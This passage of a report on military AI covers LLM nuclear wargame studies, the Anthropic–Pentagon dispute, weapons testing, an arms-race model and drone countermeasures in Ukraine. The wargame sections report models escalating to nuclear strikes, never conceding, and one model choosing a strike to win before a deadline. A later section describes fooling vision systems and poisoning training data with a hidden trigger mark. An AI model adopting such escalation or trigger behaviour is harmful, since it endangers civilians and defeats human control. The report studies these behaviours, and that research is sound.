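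He also built in accidents. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of moving up the escalation ladder by one to three rungs, and only the side that made the move knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, which is about what we would expect, since 20 nuclear-level actions with a 10% chance each would have an 88% chance of producing at least one accident.

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, while the other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns at most.

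| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 450 or more ("tactical use") | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the battle area, in 95% of games (20 of 21). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for all 40 turns. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

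The 95% figure has caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used it for threats of nuclear strikes, and Payne also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. His count of tactical use is also flawed, because it seems to include every action that scored 450 or more, and two of those actions are only threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a last warning before doing so.

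The resulting error is probably small. Payne writes that three times, a strategic threat came before any nuclear use. If these were three different games and nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them, the true figure would be 17 games out of 21, or 81%.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never did.

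GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. Its most escalatory action in a typical game was moving tactical weapons forward when there was no deadline, and threatening cities or giving a last warning when there was one. On the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on territory. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won.

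Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. He thinks this training may set a high threshold for escalation rather than forbid it. He can't prove this because OpenAI has not published the details of the training. His hypothesis is nearly the opposite of the one Panda and Reddie attribute to him, that the training makes models more likely to escalate.

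The models made about 650 choices in total and never made a concession, although the ladder offered eight kinds, from symbolic gestures to surrender. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules may explain much of this. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count toward victory. A state that conceded lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The models couldn't see the scores, but after each turn they could see who was gaining territory. A model's refusal to concede could therefore reflect either aggression or good play under these rules.

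The scenario text also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In another, he told them that their opponent planned to overthrow their government and that "all options must be considered". Both scenarios had deadlines, so the alarming text could have changed GPT-5.2's behavior as much as the deadline did. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

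The change is unlikely to be luck. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, but none of the four without a deadline. If its wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, the chance of that would be about 3%. The mineral contest is some evidence that the deadline mattered, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there even though the nation's survival was not at stake. But Payne had also told the models that whoever held more territory at the deadline would get everything.

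Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested a different set of rules. Their AI players, Red and Blue, were nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute. The players could make any move they could describe, and they set their own aims. In the first version, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides avoided war without staging any demonstrations. In the third, they gave Red the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear launches soon followed.

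League and Dawson suggest that the goal, rather than the model's disposition, caused the escalation. But they played each version only a few times, and they admit that they can't tell whether the missing goal or the missing menu explains the difference from Payne's results. Even if they are right, this is only partly reassuring, because Rivera and colleagues expect that armies using such models would also give them goals, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one.

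Panda and Reddie offer another explanation, that models have learned from a one-sided set of texts. Classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

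League and Dawson saw something similar in Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Payne's states, with their Cold War leaders and arsenals, could likewise have prompted the models to recite Cold War strategy. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same background, and that the actual Cold War ended without nuclear use. This reply works against the idea that the models simply recited history, but less well against Panda and Reddie, since the strategists they mention wrote a great deal about nuclear wars that never happened.

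Payne considers two further reasons why the models crossed the nuclear threshold so easily. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or the human taboo against nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks because it has never faced enough pressure to break. Having people play the same game would help to decide between these explanations. Payne did not do this, so his results do not show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons under its rules.

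### One question at a time

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The Chinese model ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear force least often, 8% of the time. GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, at 23%, but nearly all of its nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, although it was also the model most likely to choose not to escalate.

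These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because they count single answers and his count whole games. An average game in his tournament had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 choices. If every choice carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one strike. Strikes in 20 of 21 games would require a chance of about 9% per choice, or about 5% if the true count is 17 games. So game length accounts for a lot of the difference. The rest could come from the rules, the pressure of losing, or the choice of models, since only GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

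The models' answers to the benchmark were also unstable, so a commander could often get different advice by asking again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be sensible, since a state with weak conventional forces has more reason to rely on nuclear threats, or the models could be repeating North Korea's reputation. Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell which from their study design. For three of the models, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike also made nuclear choices more common.

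Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. All of Payne's games were in English.

The wording can also make models more restrained. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight newer models played out a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty. All eight escalated more after reading text that primed them for coercion, while an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. "Escalation" in this game included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result doesn't show that an appeal to norms would stop a nuclear strike.

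The lack of real stakes affects all these experiments, but it is hard to say in which direction. Rivera and colleagues falsely told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and nobody knows whether the models would have acted differently if that were true. The lack of stakes may also affect people. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. One suggested reason was that abstraction kept players from feeling how serious their decisions were.

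### Choosing escalation or drifting into it

Two systems can climb Payne's ladder even if neither is aggressive by itself. Suppose a system always goes one rung above its opponent's last move. It would go no further than a formal protest if its opponent kept its forces at their starting positions, but two such systems facing each other would reach the first nuclear strike on the sixteenth move.

The rule doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and testing either system against a peaceful opponent would not reveal the danger. As when two swarms exchange fire, faster moves leave people less time to step in. They would have about two weeks at one move a day, or 16 seconds at one move a second.

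Payne's games offer some evidence of how models respond to each other's moves. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level actions, so the exchange usually continued after a nuclear threat. The models also misread each other. In one game, Claude was close to winning with a turn to spare and took GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. At low levels of conflict, Claude reliably did what it announced, but at nuclear levels it usually did more. That would make it hard for an opponent to tell a limited move from the start of a larger one.

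In three games of the same scenario, about a test of alliances, the pairing of models seemed to affect how far the conflict escalated. Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities, Claude and GPT-5.2 reached a nuclear attack on a military base, and GPT-5.2 against itself stayed at nuclear announcements. GPT-5.2 never went beyond a nuclear demonstration in this scenario, even against Claude, so the attack was Claude's choice. It is better evidence that a model chose escalation than that two models drifted into it.

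| Study | Who made the decisions | Evidence that models choose escalation | Evidence of escalation through interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | People with imagined autonomous forces | None | Some, from one game |
| Rivera and colleagues | One model playing eight nations | Some, without a human comparison | Some, but hard to separate from the model's own choices |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 107 experts, and models simulating players | Good, because of the human comparison, but the models are old | Little |
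| Payne | Three models in pairs | Some, under rules that rewarded it | Some, without time pressure in seconds |
| League and Dawson | AI players with free choice of moves | Suggests that goals matter | Little |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models answering separate questions | Good, for single answers | None |

None of the games between models tested speed. Each turn ended only after every player had moved, and Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time allowed for each. GPT-5.2's behavior near a deadline is a reason to worry about giving a model a goal and a last chance to achieve it, but it is not evidence that faster weapons make war more likely. RAND's players did report escalation caused by speed, but they were people deciding how hypothetical machines would behave.

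### Games that could settle the matter

League and Dawson propose starting with a few hundred games using one fixed version of a model and one crisis. Researchers would vary only whether the model picks its moves from a menu and whether the game gives it a goal. If half of all games end in nuclear use, increasing the sample from 21 games to 200 would cut the margin of error from about 21 percentage points to about 7.

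The same design could separate chosen from interactive escalation if it included a scripted opponent that never escalates. A model that used nuclear weapons against this opponent would be choosing escalation. If it used them only against other models, interaction would be the likelier cause. Human experts should play the same versions of the game, because a model that uses nuclear weapons in half its games is much more alarming if the experts use them in a tenth of theirs than if they also use them in half.

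Armies are more likely to use models as advisers than to put them in charge, so some of the experts should play with a model's advice and some without it. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, worries that automation bias and complacency could make aggressive advice more dangerous. Researchers could test this by prompting the model to recommend escalation to some teams, without telling them, and measuring how often those teams followed its advice.

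Testing the effect of speed requires a different kind of exercise. An army could have two companies each build control software for a drone swarm, without seeing the other's code, and let the swarms meet on a test range with simulated weapons. The organizers would introduce a false alarm, like the glint of sunlight in Altmann and Sauer's example, and make each swarm wait one second, one minute or ten minutes before responding, depending on the run. Officers on both sides would watch and could call a halt.

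The most useful data would be the number of simulated shots after each false alarm, how often the officers intervened, and whether they did so in time. If the shooting stopped without intervention even with a one-second delay between replies, the fear of flash war would look exaggerated for those two systems. If it escalated with a one-second delay but officers reliably stopped it with a one-minute delay, forcing a delay would be very useful. If it kept escalating even with a ten-minute delay, the army would also have to change the rules its software follows when it detects an apparent attack.

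## Whether testing and restraint give an advantage away

An army that spends longer testing a weapon gets a better weapon later. In a hypothetical case, a drone hits its target 60% of the time today and would hit it 90% of the time after six months of testing and repairs. If the army flies the same number of drones every month, waiting produces more hits only if it will need the drones for more than 18 months. If each miss does as much harm as a hit does good, for instance by killing friendly soldiers, waiting is better if the army will need the drones for more than eight months. Waiting therefore suits a country at peace better than one under attack.

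The calculation assumes that the army learns something during the six months, which doesn't always happen.

### The Union's rifles

The Union generals who distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles in the American Civil War gave up a large advantage in firepower. A trained soldier could fire a muzzle-loader about three times a minute. The Spencer repeater held seven cartridges and could fire more than four times as fast.

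James Ripley, the Union's chief of ordnance, thought soldiers with repeating rifles would waste ammunition. He also didn't want to supply many kinds of cartridge to an army that was growing by hundreds of thousands of men. His caution was reasonable in 1861, when the company that made the Spencer repeating rifle was still setting up its factory, and its first deliveries were late. His caution was hard to defend by the summer of 1863, after a brigade whose men had offered to pay for their own Spencers had used them successfully in battle. President Lincoln tried a Spencer that August, and Ripley lost his post in September.

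The army learned nothing from most of the delay. A trial with one regiment could have shown within months whether soldiers wasted ammunition and whether supply officers could keep them supplied. The Union also had little reason to fear that the Confederacy would copy the Spencer, because the rifle needed metal cartridges that the Confederacy struggled to make.

### Two limits on Claude

The best-known recent dispute over restraint began with a contract worth up to $200 million, which the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

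In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. The company also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

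The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic ruled out, but it still required permission for all lawful purposes, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). If that was true, the two limits barely restricted it at the time. Its objection makes more sense as a worry about later wars and about who would decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technologist, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which nobody would have time to do during a missile attack.

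Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch off a model it had already delivered. An officer who broke the terms in an emergency would have risked a contract dispute afterwards, but the software would have kept running.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei refused on 26 February.

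### The supply-chain label in court

The law Hegseth used first defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system used for national security. Congress passed that law out of concern about attacks through a globalized technology industry. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its sensitive systems.

President Trump and Hegseth went much further on 27 February. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal label followed in early March.

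Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and he complained that the company had become hostile in the press. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government did not rebut this. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

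On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused the supply-chain law. It also said the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington over a second label, which Hegseth had applied under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Only the federal appeals court there could review that label. In April the court refused to suspend it while the case went on, and said it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s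 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

The two courts treated the unpredictability of AI differently. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the court saw no reason to single it out. In Washington, Judge Neomi Rao also called the model a "black box", but she and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that unpredictable software from a supplier the government didn't trust could be enough of a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The lack of trust matters to that argument because, if unpredictability were enough by itself, the Pentagon would have to label Claude's replacements too.

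Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned in a legal brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has often reversed panels that sided with the president. As of late November, the case was still open and the second label was still in effect.

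### What replacing Claude cost

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but the model was built into too many systems. The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using it, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

Part of the delay came from the department's own safeguards. Scientific American reported that engineers had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified network. The magazine also noted that each model fails in its own way, so analysts who had learned when to doubt Claude would have to start again with another model.

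Michael said the change had "been great" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users of the Maven intelligence system liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He also thought it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He had an incentive to describe his own policy as a success, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison of what analysts could do before and after the change.

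An anonymous official was less positive, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. But the main reasons were that GenAI.mil couldn't run the official's own agents or work inside an email inbox, so the comparison reflects the Pentagon's platform more than the models on it.

Anthropic's restraint seems to have hurt Anthropic much more than the United States. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines, although Amodei privately dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". If every leading company had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or build its own.

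### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy is looser than Anthropic's. Directive 3000.09 allows lethal autonomous weapons if developers show that the weapons work and senior officials approve them.

The 2023 version requires realistic tests of both hardware and software, including tests against an enemy that adapts and tries countermeasures. The weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. Operators need training and controls they can understand. When developers change the software, they have to test it again to make sure they have not broken anything. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior officials' review.

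The review the White House ordered in 2026 did not by itself repeal any of this. But because the directive is a policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress, whereas changing a contract requires the other party's consent. That may be why both sides fought so hard over two sentences about uses the Pentagon said it didn't intend.

The directive's tests can take a long time if the army wants to be very sure that a weapon is reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. At ten flights a day, 300 trials take a month and 3,000 take most of a year. If a drone's software changes every few weeks, as in Ukraine, a new version may be ready before the old one has passed.

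An army can accept less certainty that a weapon will work when a failure would do little harm. An interceptor drone that misses a Shahed wastes a few thousand dollars, and the crew can launch another. It makes sense to test such a drone in combat and fix problems as crews report them, as long as it is very unlikely to hit anything else.

### Why Replicator stalled

The Replicator drone program's slow deliveries are a poor example of American caution. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced the program in August 2023 and promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the Pentagon had received only hundreds.

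The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that some of the systems were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build in the numbers the Pentagon wanted. Officials also struggled to find software that could control large groups of drones from different manufacturers. The Navy had similar trouble with uncrewed boats. In a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled and another ran into it.

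None of these problems involved a finished weapon waiting for a safety review. Less testing would have given soldiers the same unreliable drones sooner, without speeding up production. The short deadline may even have made things worse by encouraging officials to choose products that weren't ready.

The F-35 fighter was also both rushed and slow to arrive. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the jet went into production before its first test flight, which Frank Kendall later called "acquisition malpractice", yet it took 25 years to go from initial idea to first operational deployment. The paper concludes that a slow bureaucracy does not prevent poor testing.

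### A measured price: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Estimates of how much capability restraint gives up are usually guesses, but the Chinese AI company Moonshot measured the loss in one case. To make its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, released in October 2026, less useful to criminals, the company removed material about cyberattacks from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

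Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model. A rival that did not hold back would be ahead on this test, but by much less than a full generation.

How much the 9.5 points would matter in a cyberattack depends on how many steps must succeed and how many tries the attacker gets. If an attacker needed five steps in a row to succeed, and each had the same chance as a task on the test, the unrestricted model would complete the attack 61% of the time and the restricted one 35%. If the attacker needed only one success and could try twice, the unrestricted model would succeed 99% of the time and the restricted one 96%. So this kind of restraint could seriously hinder an intelligence agency with one chance to get into a network but barely affect a criminal who can keep trying, which is the opposite of what Moonshot presumably wanted.

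The example is also a limited guide to military restraint, because Moonshot deliberately made its model worse at something, while testing a weapon doesn't have to make it worse.

### The tests that the V-22 skipped

Haste can also do harm, and the V-22 Osprey is a particularly clear example because investigators counted the missing tests. The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. If a rotor descends too quickly, it can sink into its own turbulent air and lose lift, which engineers call a vortex ring state. When this happens to only one of the V-22's two rotors, the aircraft can roll over.

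The V-22 program planned 103 tests of a hazard called vortex ring state but ran 33, according to a government investigation cited in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. The investigators blamed "schedule pressures". In April 2000 a V-22 entered a vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19 service members. The program manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

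Even if all 33 tests had been identical and successful, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 9%. Success in all 103 would have lowered that limit to about 3%. In practice such tests cover different speeds and rates of descent, so skipping two-thirds of them can leave testers not knowing what happens in some ordinary landings.

The shortcut probably didn't even save time. After another fatal crash that December, caused by a hydraulic leak and a software fault, the Pentagon grounded the V-22 for about 17 months and did not send it to war until 2007.

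The pressure came from a budget, and no rival power was about to field a similar aircraft. This suggests that ending an arms race would not end the temptation to skip tests. The tests were meant to find the accident rate of a new kind of aircraft, which nobody knew, so the Pentagon did not knowingly accept 19 deaths in exchange for an earlier delivery.

### How untested AI fails in combat

An image-recognition program learns only which patterns in its training pictures go with which labels, so it can fail when the pictures change in a way that a person would hardly notice. The US Air Force once trained an experimental program to find a missile in images taken from an angle, then tested it on images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program gave its answers about 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time, Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021.

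A commander might have coped with a program that was right 25% of the time and reported that accuracy. The false confidence was more dangerous, because it gave officers a reason to act on wrong answers. An army will not discover this problem if it tests only on pictures like those used in training.

An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes eight US Marines who tried to get past a detection system that engineers had trained on Marines walking around. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. A human guard would have noticed the two Marines giggling under the box, but the software had learned to recognise people walking.

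An enemy can also attack the program before the battle by slipping false examples into its training data, which may teach it to ignore a vehicle that carries a particular mark. Ordinary tests will not reveal this flaw unless they happen to include the mark.

Identical copies of a program make these failures more serious. If 1,000 human pilots each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, about 100 will make one, and the attack will probably still succeed. If 1,000 drones run the same software and there is a 10% chance that the enemy knows how to fool it, the average loss is the same, but all 1,000 may fail at once. Their commander would have no warning, because the drones would have worked perfectly the day before.

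Testers were not ready for these problems when the Pentagon began its push for AI. In 2017 its JASON scientific advisers doubted that anyone could check deep neural networks with the usual methods of software engineering. A 2019 RAND assessment found that the department's testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of AI. Both judgments predate enormous improvements in AI systems, but better models also get more complicated jobs. A test good enough for a program that spots missiles may not be good enough for one that plans an air campaign.

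### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of how competition can lead careful people to skip precautions. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, which they assumed would either succeed or cause a disaster. Their model has four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams in the race.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called *µ*.
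- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team minds if a rival succeeds.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so adding safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

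Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level. The cut also makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

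Now take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, whose capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.1. If neither team knows this, both choose complete safety. The stronger team wins and there is no disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%.

If both teams know both numbers, the stronger team knows its rival is only 0.4 behind. It has to cut its own safety to 0.4 to be sure of winning even if the rival takes no precautions. This raises the risk of disaster to 60%, although the same team wins in all three cases.

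Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams could have, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | *µ* = 1 | *µ* = 2 | *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 23% |

The risk falls as *µ* rises because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. Adding teams usually raises the risk. When no team knows anything, the risk at *µ* = 2 is 0% with two teams and 60% with five.

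Less enmity lowers the risk, and it can change which kind of knowledge is dangerous. If *e* falls to 0.5 with two teams and *µ* = 1, the risk is 0% with no knowledge, 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore don't recommend secrecy in every case. They also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that reduces enmity.

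The result about knowledge is a problem for anyone who wants to calm a race by publishing each side's progress, but it depends on how close the race is. In the example with *e* = 1, a team that knows it leads by 1 or more takes every precaution, because its rival can't catch up. A government with good evidence of a comfortable lead can therefore test without being overtaken, while one with a narrow lead may be better off not knowing how narrow it is.

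Military competition differs from the model in several ways. The first army to field a drone does not win everything, and its rivals may soon copy the drone. An accident with one weapon would usually hurt far fewer people than the disaster in the model. Governments also guess at each other's progress and often guess wrong, while the teams in the model either know each other's progress or know that they don't know it.

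The assumption that safety always slows a team down matters most here. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion listed under *ai arms race*, objected that teams would need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is easy to add to the model. If the first half of the safety scale did not slow a team down, no team would have a reason to choose a safety level below 0.5, and the risk of disaster could never exceed 50%, which is better than with no precautions but still terrible.

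### When safety is part of capability

Whether making a weapon safer also makes it less capable depends largely on whether an army changes how it uses the weapon or improves the weapon itself. Suppose an interceptor fires when its software rates a target as fairly likely to be a Shahed. It attacks 95 of every 100 Shaheds, but also 4 of every 100 friendly aircraft. If the army sets it to fire only when the software rates a target as very likely to be a Shahed, it might attack 80 of every 100 Shaheds and 1 of every 100 friendly aircraft, so 15 more Shaheds would get through.

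If engineers find in tests that the software confuses friendly aircraft with Shaheds at dusk, and retrain it on dusk pictures, it might attack 93 Shaheds and still only 1 friendly aircraft. The army would then get nearly all of the safety while giving up attacks on 2 Shaheds instead of 15. (These numbers are also invented.) Retraining mostly takes time and money, and the delay matters more if the army needs the interceptor urgently.

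Some limits will always give away some military advantage. A military that requires a person to approve every shot will lose some fights that last two seconds, however good its software is. If it bans a whole type of weapon, it gives up whatever that weapon could have done. A government may still accept these disadvantages because it cares about civilians or about not starting a war by accident.

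Much of what people call safety is in an army's own interest because, as Horowitz says, armies want weapons that work. A drone that attacks its own side, or that an enemy can defeat with a cardboard box, is a bad weapon. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* criticises American defence leaders for sometimes describing safety as a burden their adversaries don't carry, and argues that reliable weapons are a strength in the long run. An American commission on AI expected Russia and China to field systems with less rigorous testing. If it was right, they may get their weapons first but discover in battle the faults that testing would have revealed. The United States would benefit from those faults only if it survived until the weapons failed, and if their failure didn't start a larger war.

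## How long an advantage lasts, and what that does to strategy

An army loses less by waiting if its rival's lead would soon disappear anyway. In Ukraine, new drone designs have tended to give their owner an edge for months rather than years. A weapon in use leaves wreckage, and soldiers who survive it can describe what it did. The enemy can then copy the weapon, find a way to defeat it, or both.

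### From radio to fibre to on-board guidance

At first, pilots flew small attack drones by radio, so the obvious counter was jamming. During 2024 both armies spent heavily on jammers to protect vehicles and other valuable targets, the Kyiv Independent reports. Ukraine's jammers were very effective when it invaded Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024. Its forces had worked out which frequencies the Russian drones used and brought enough equipment to block them (Oncea (2025), in *Russia Turns To Fiber Optic Drones, Ukraine Looks For Response*).

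Russia responded with the Prince Vandal of Novgorod, a drone that unwinds a thin optical fibre behind it as it flies. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture, so jamming has no effect. Russian forces reportedly first used the drone in combat on 13 August, a week into the invasion. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024), which takes this date from Russian sources, adds that an enemy can cut the link only by damaging the fibre.

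Russia can't have designed its fiber-optic drone in a week. The Association of Old Crows, a society for electronic warfare specialists, dates the first ones to spring 2024, but *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* (RBC-Ukraine) says Ukrainian troops first recorded them in the Sumy region that autumn. The dates probably refer to different things, such as early trials and the drone's arrival on another part of the front. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) describes the fighting in Kursk as the drone's first use in large numbers, so August 2024 is the best date for that.

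The idea was old, as the American TOW anti-tank missile trailed a wire during the Cold War. Russia's lead therefore came from building fibre-optic drones first, and it didn't last long. Ukrainian forces adopted them in early 2025, about six months after Kursk, according to Army Recognition's *Electronic Warfare How Fiber-Optic FPV Drones Are Redefining the Ukrainian Battlefield*.

In early 2024, Ukrainian engineers were sure the industry would choose machine vision to counter jamming, because this form of AI lets a drone follow its target without a signal. The government announced a first tender for such drones that summer. But machine vision needs a trained neural network, careful assembly and months of testing, and some manufacturers sent drones to the front with weak guidance software. "Machine vision isn't developing as fast as we'd expected", the head of the drone maker Vyriy said in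 Ukrainska Pravda's *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (2025).

Because of the cable, a fibre-optic drone is more expensive than a radio one, has a shorter range, turns less well and carries less explosive. The head of the company that makes the Prince Vandal said that the fibre broke in one or two of every ten launches. The radio drone is therefore better where there are no jammers. But if jammers stop 70% of radio drones and broken fibres stop 15% of fibre-optic ones, a fibre-optic drone is nearly three times as likely to reach its target.

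Fibre-optic drones resist jamming, but they never replaced radio drones. Ukraine's drone forces told RBC-Ukraine that fibre-optic models made up about 15 to 20% of Russia's first-person-view drones. The Russians also used them to destroy jammers, which made ordinary radio drones useful again and may be why radio stayed in use.

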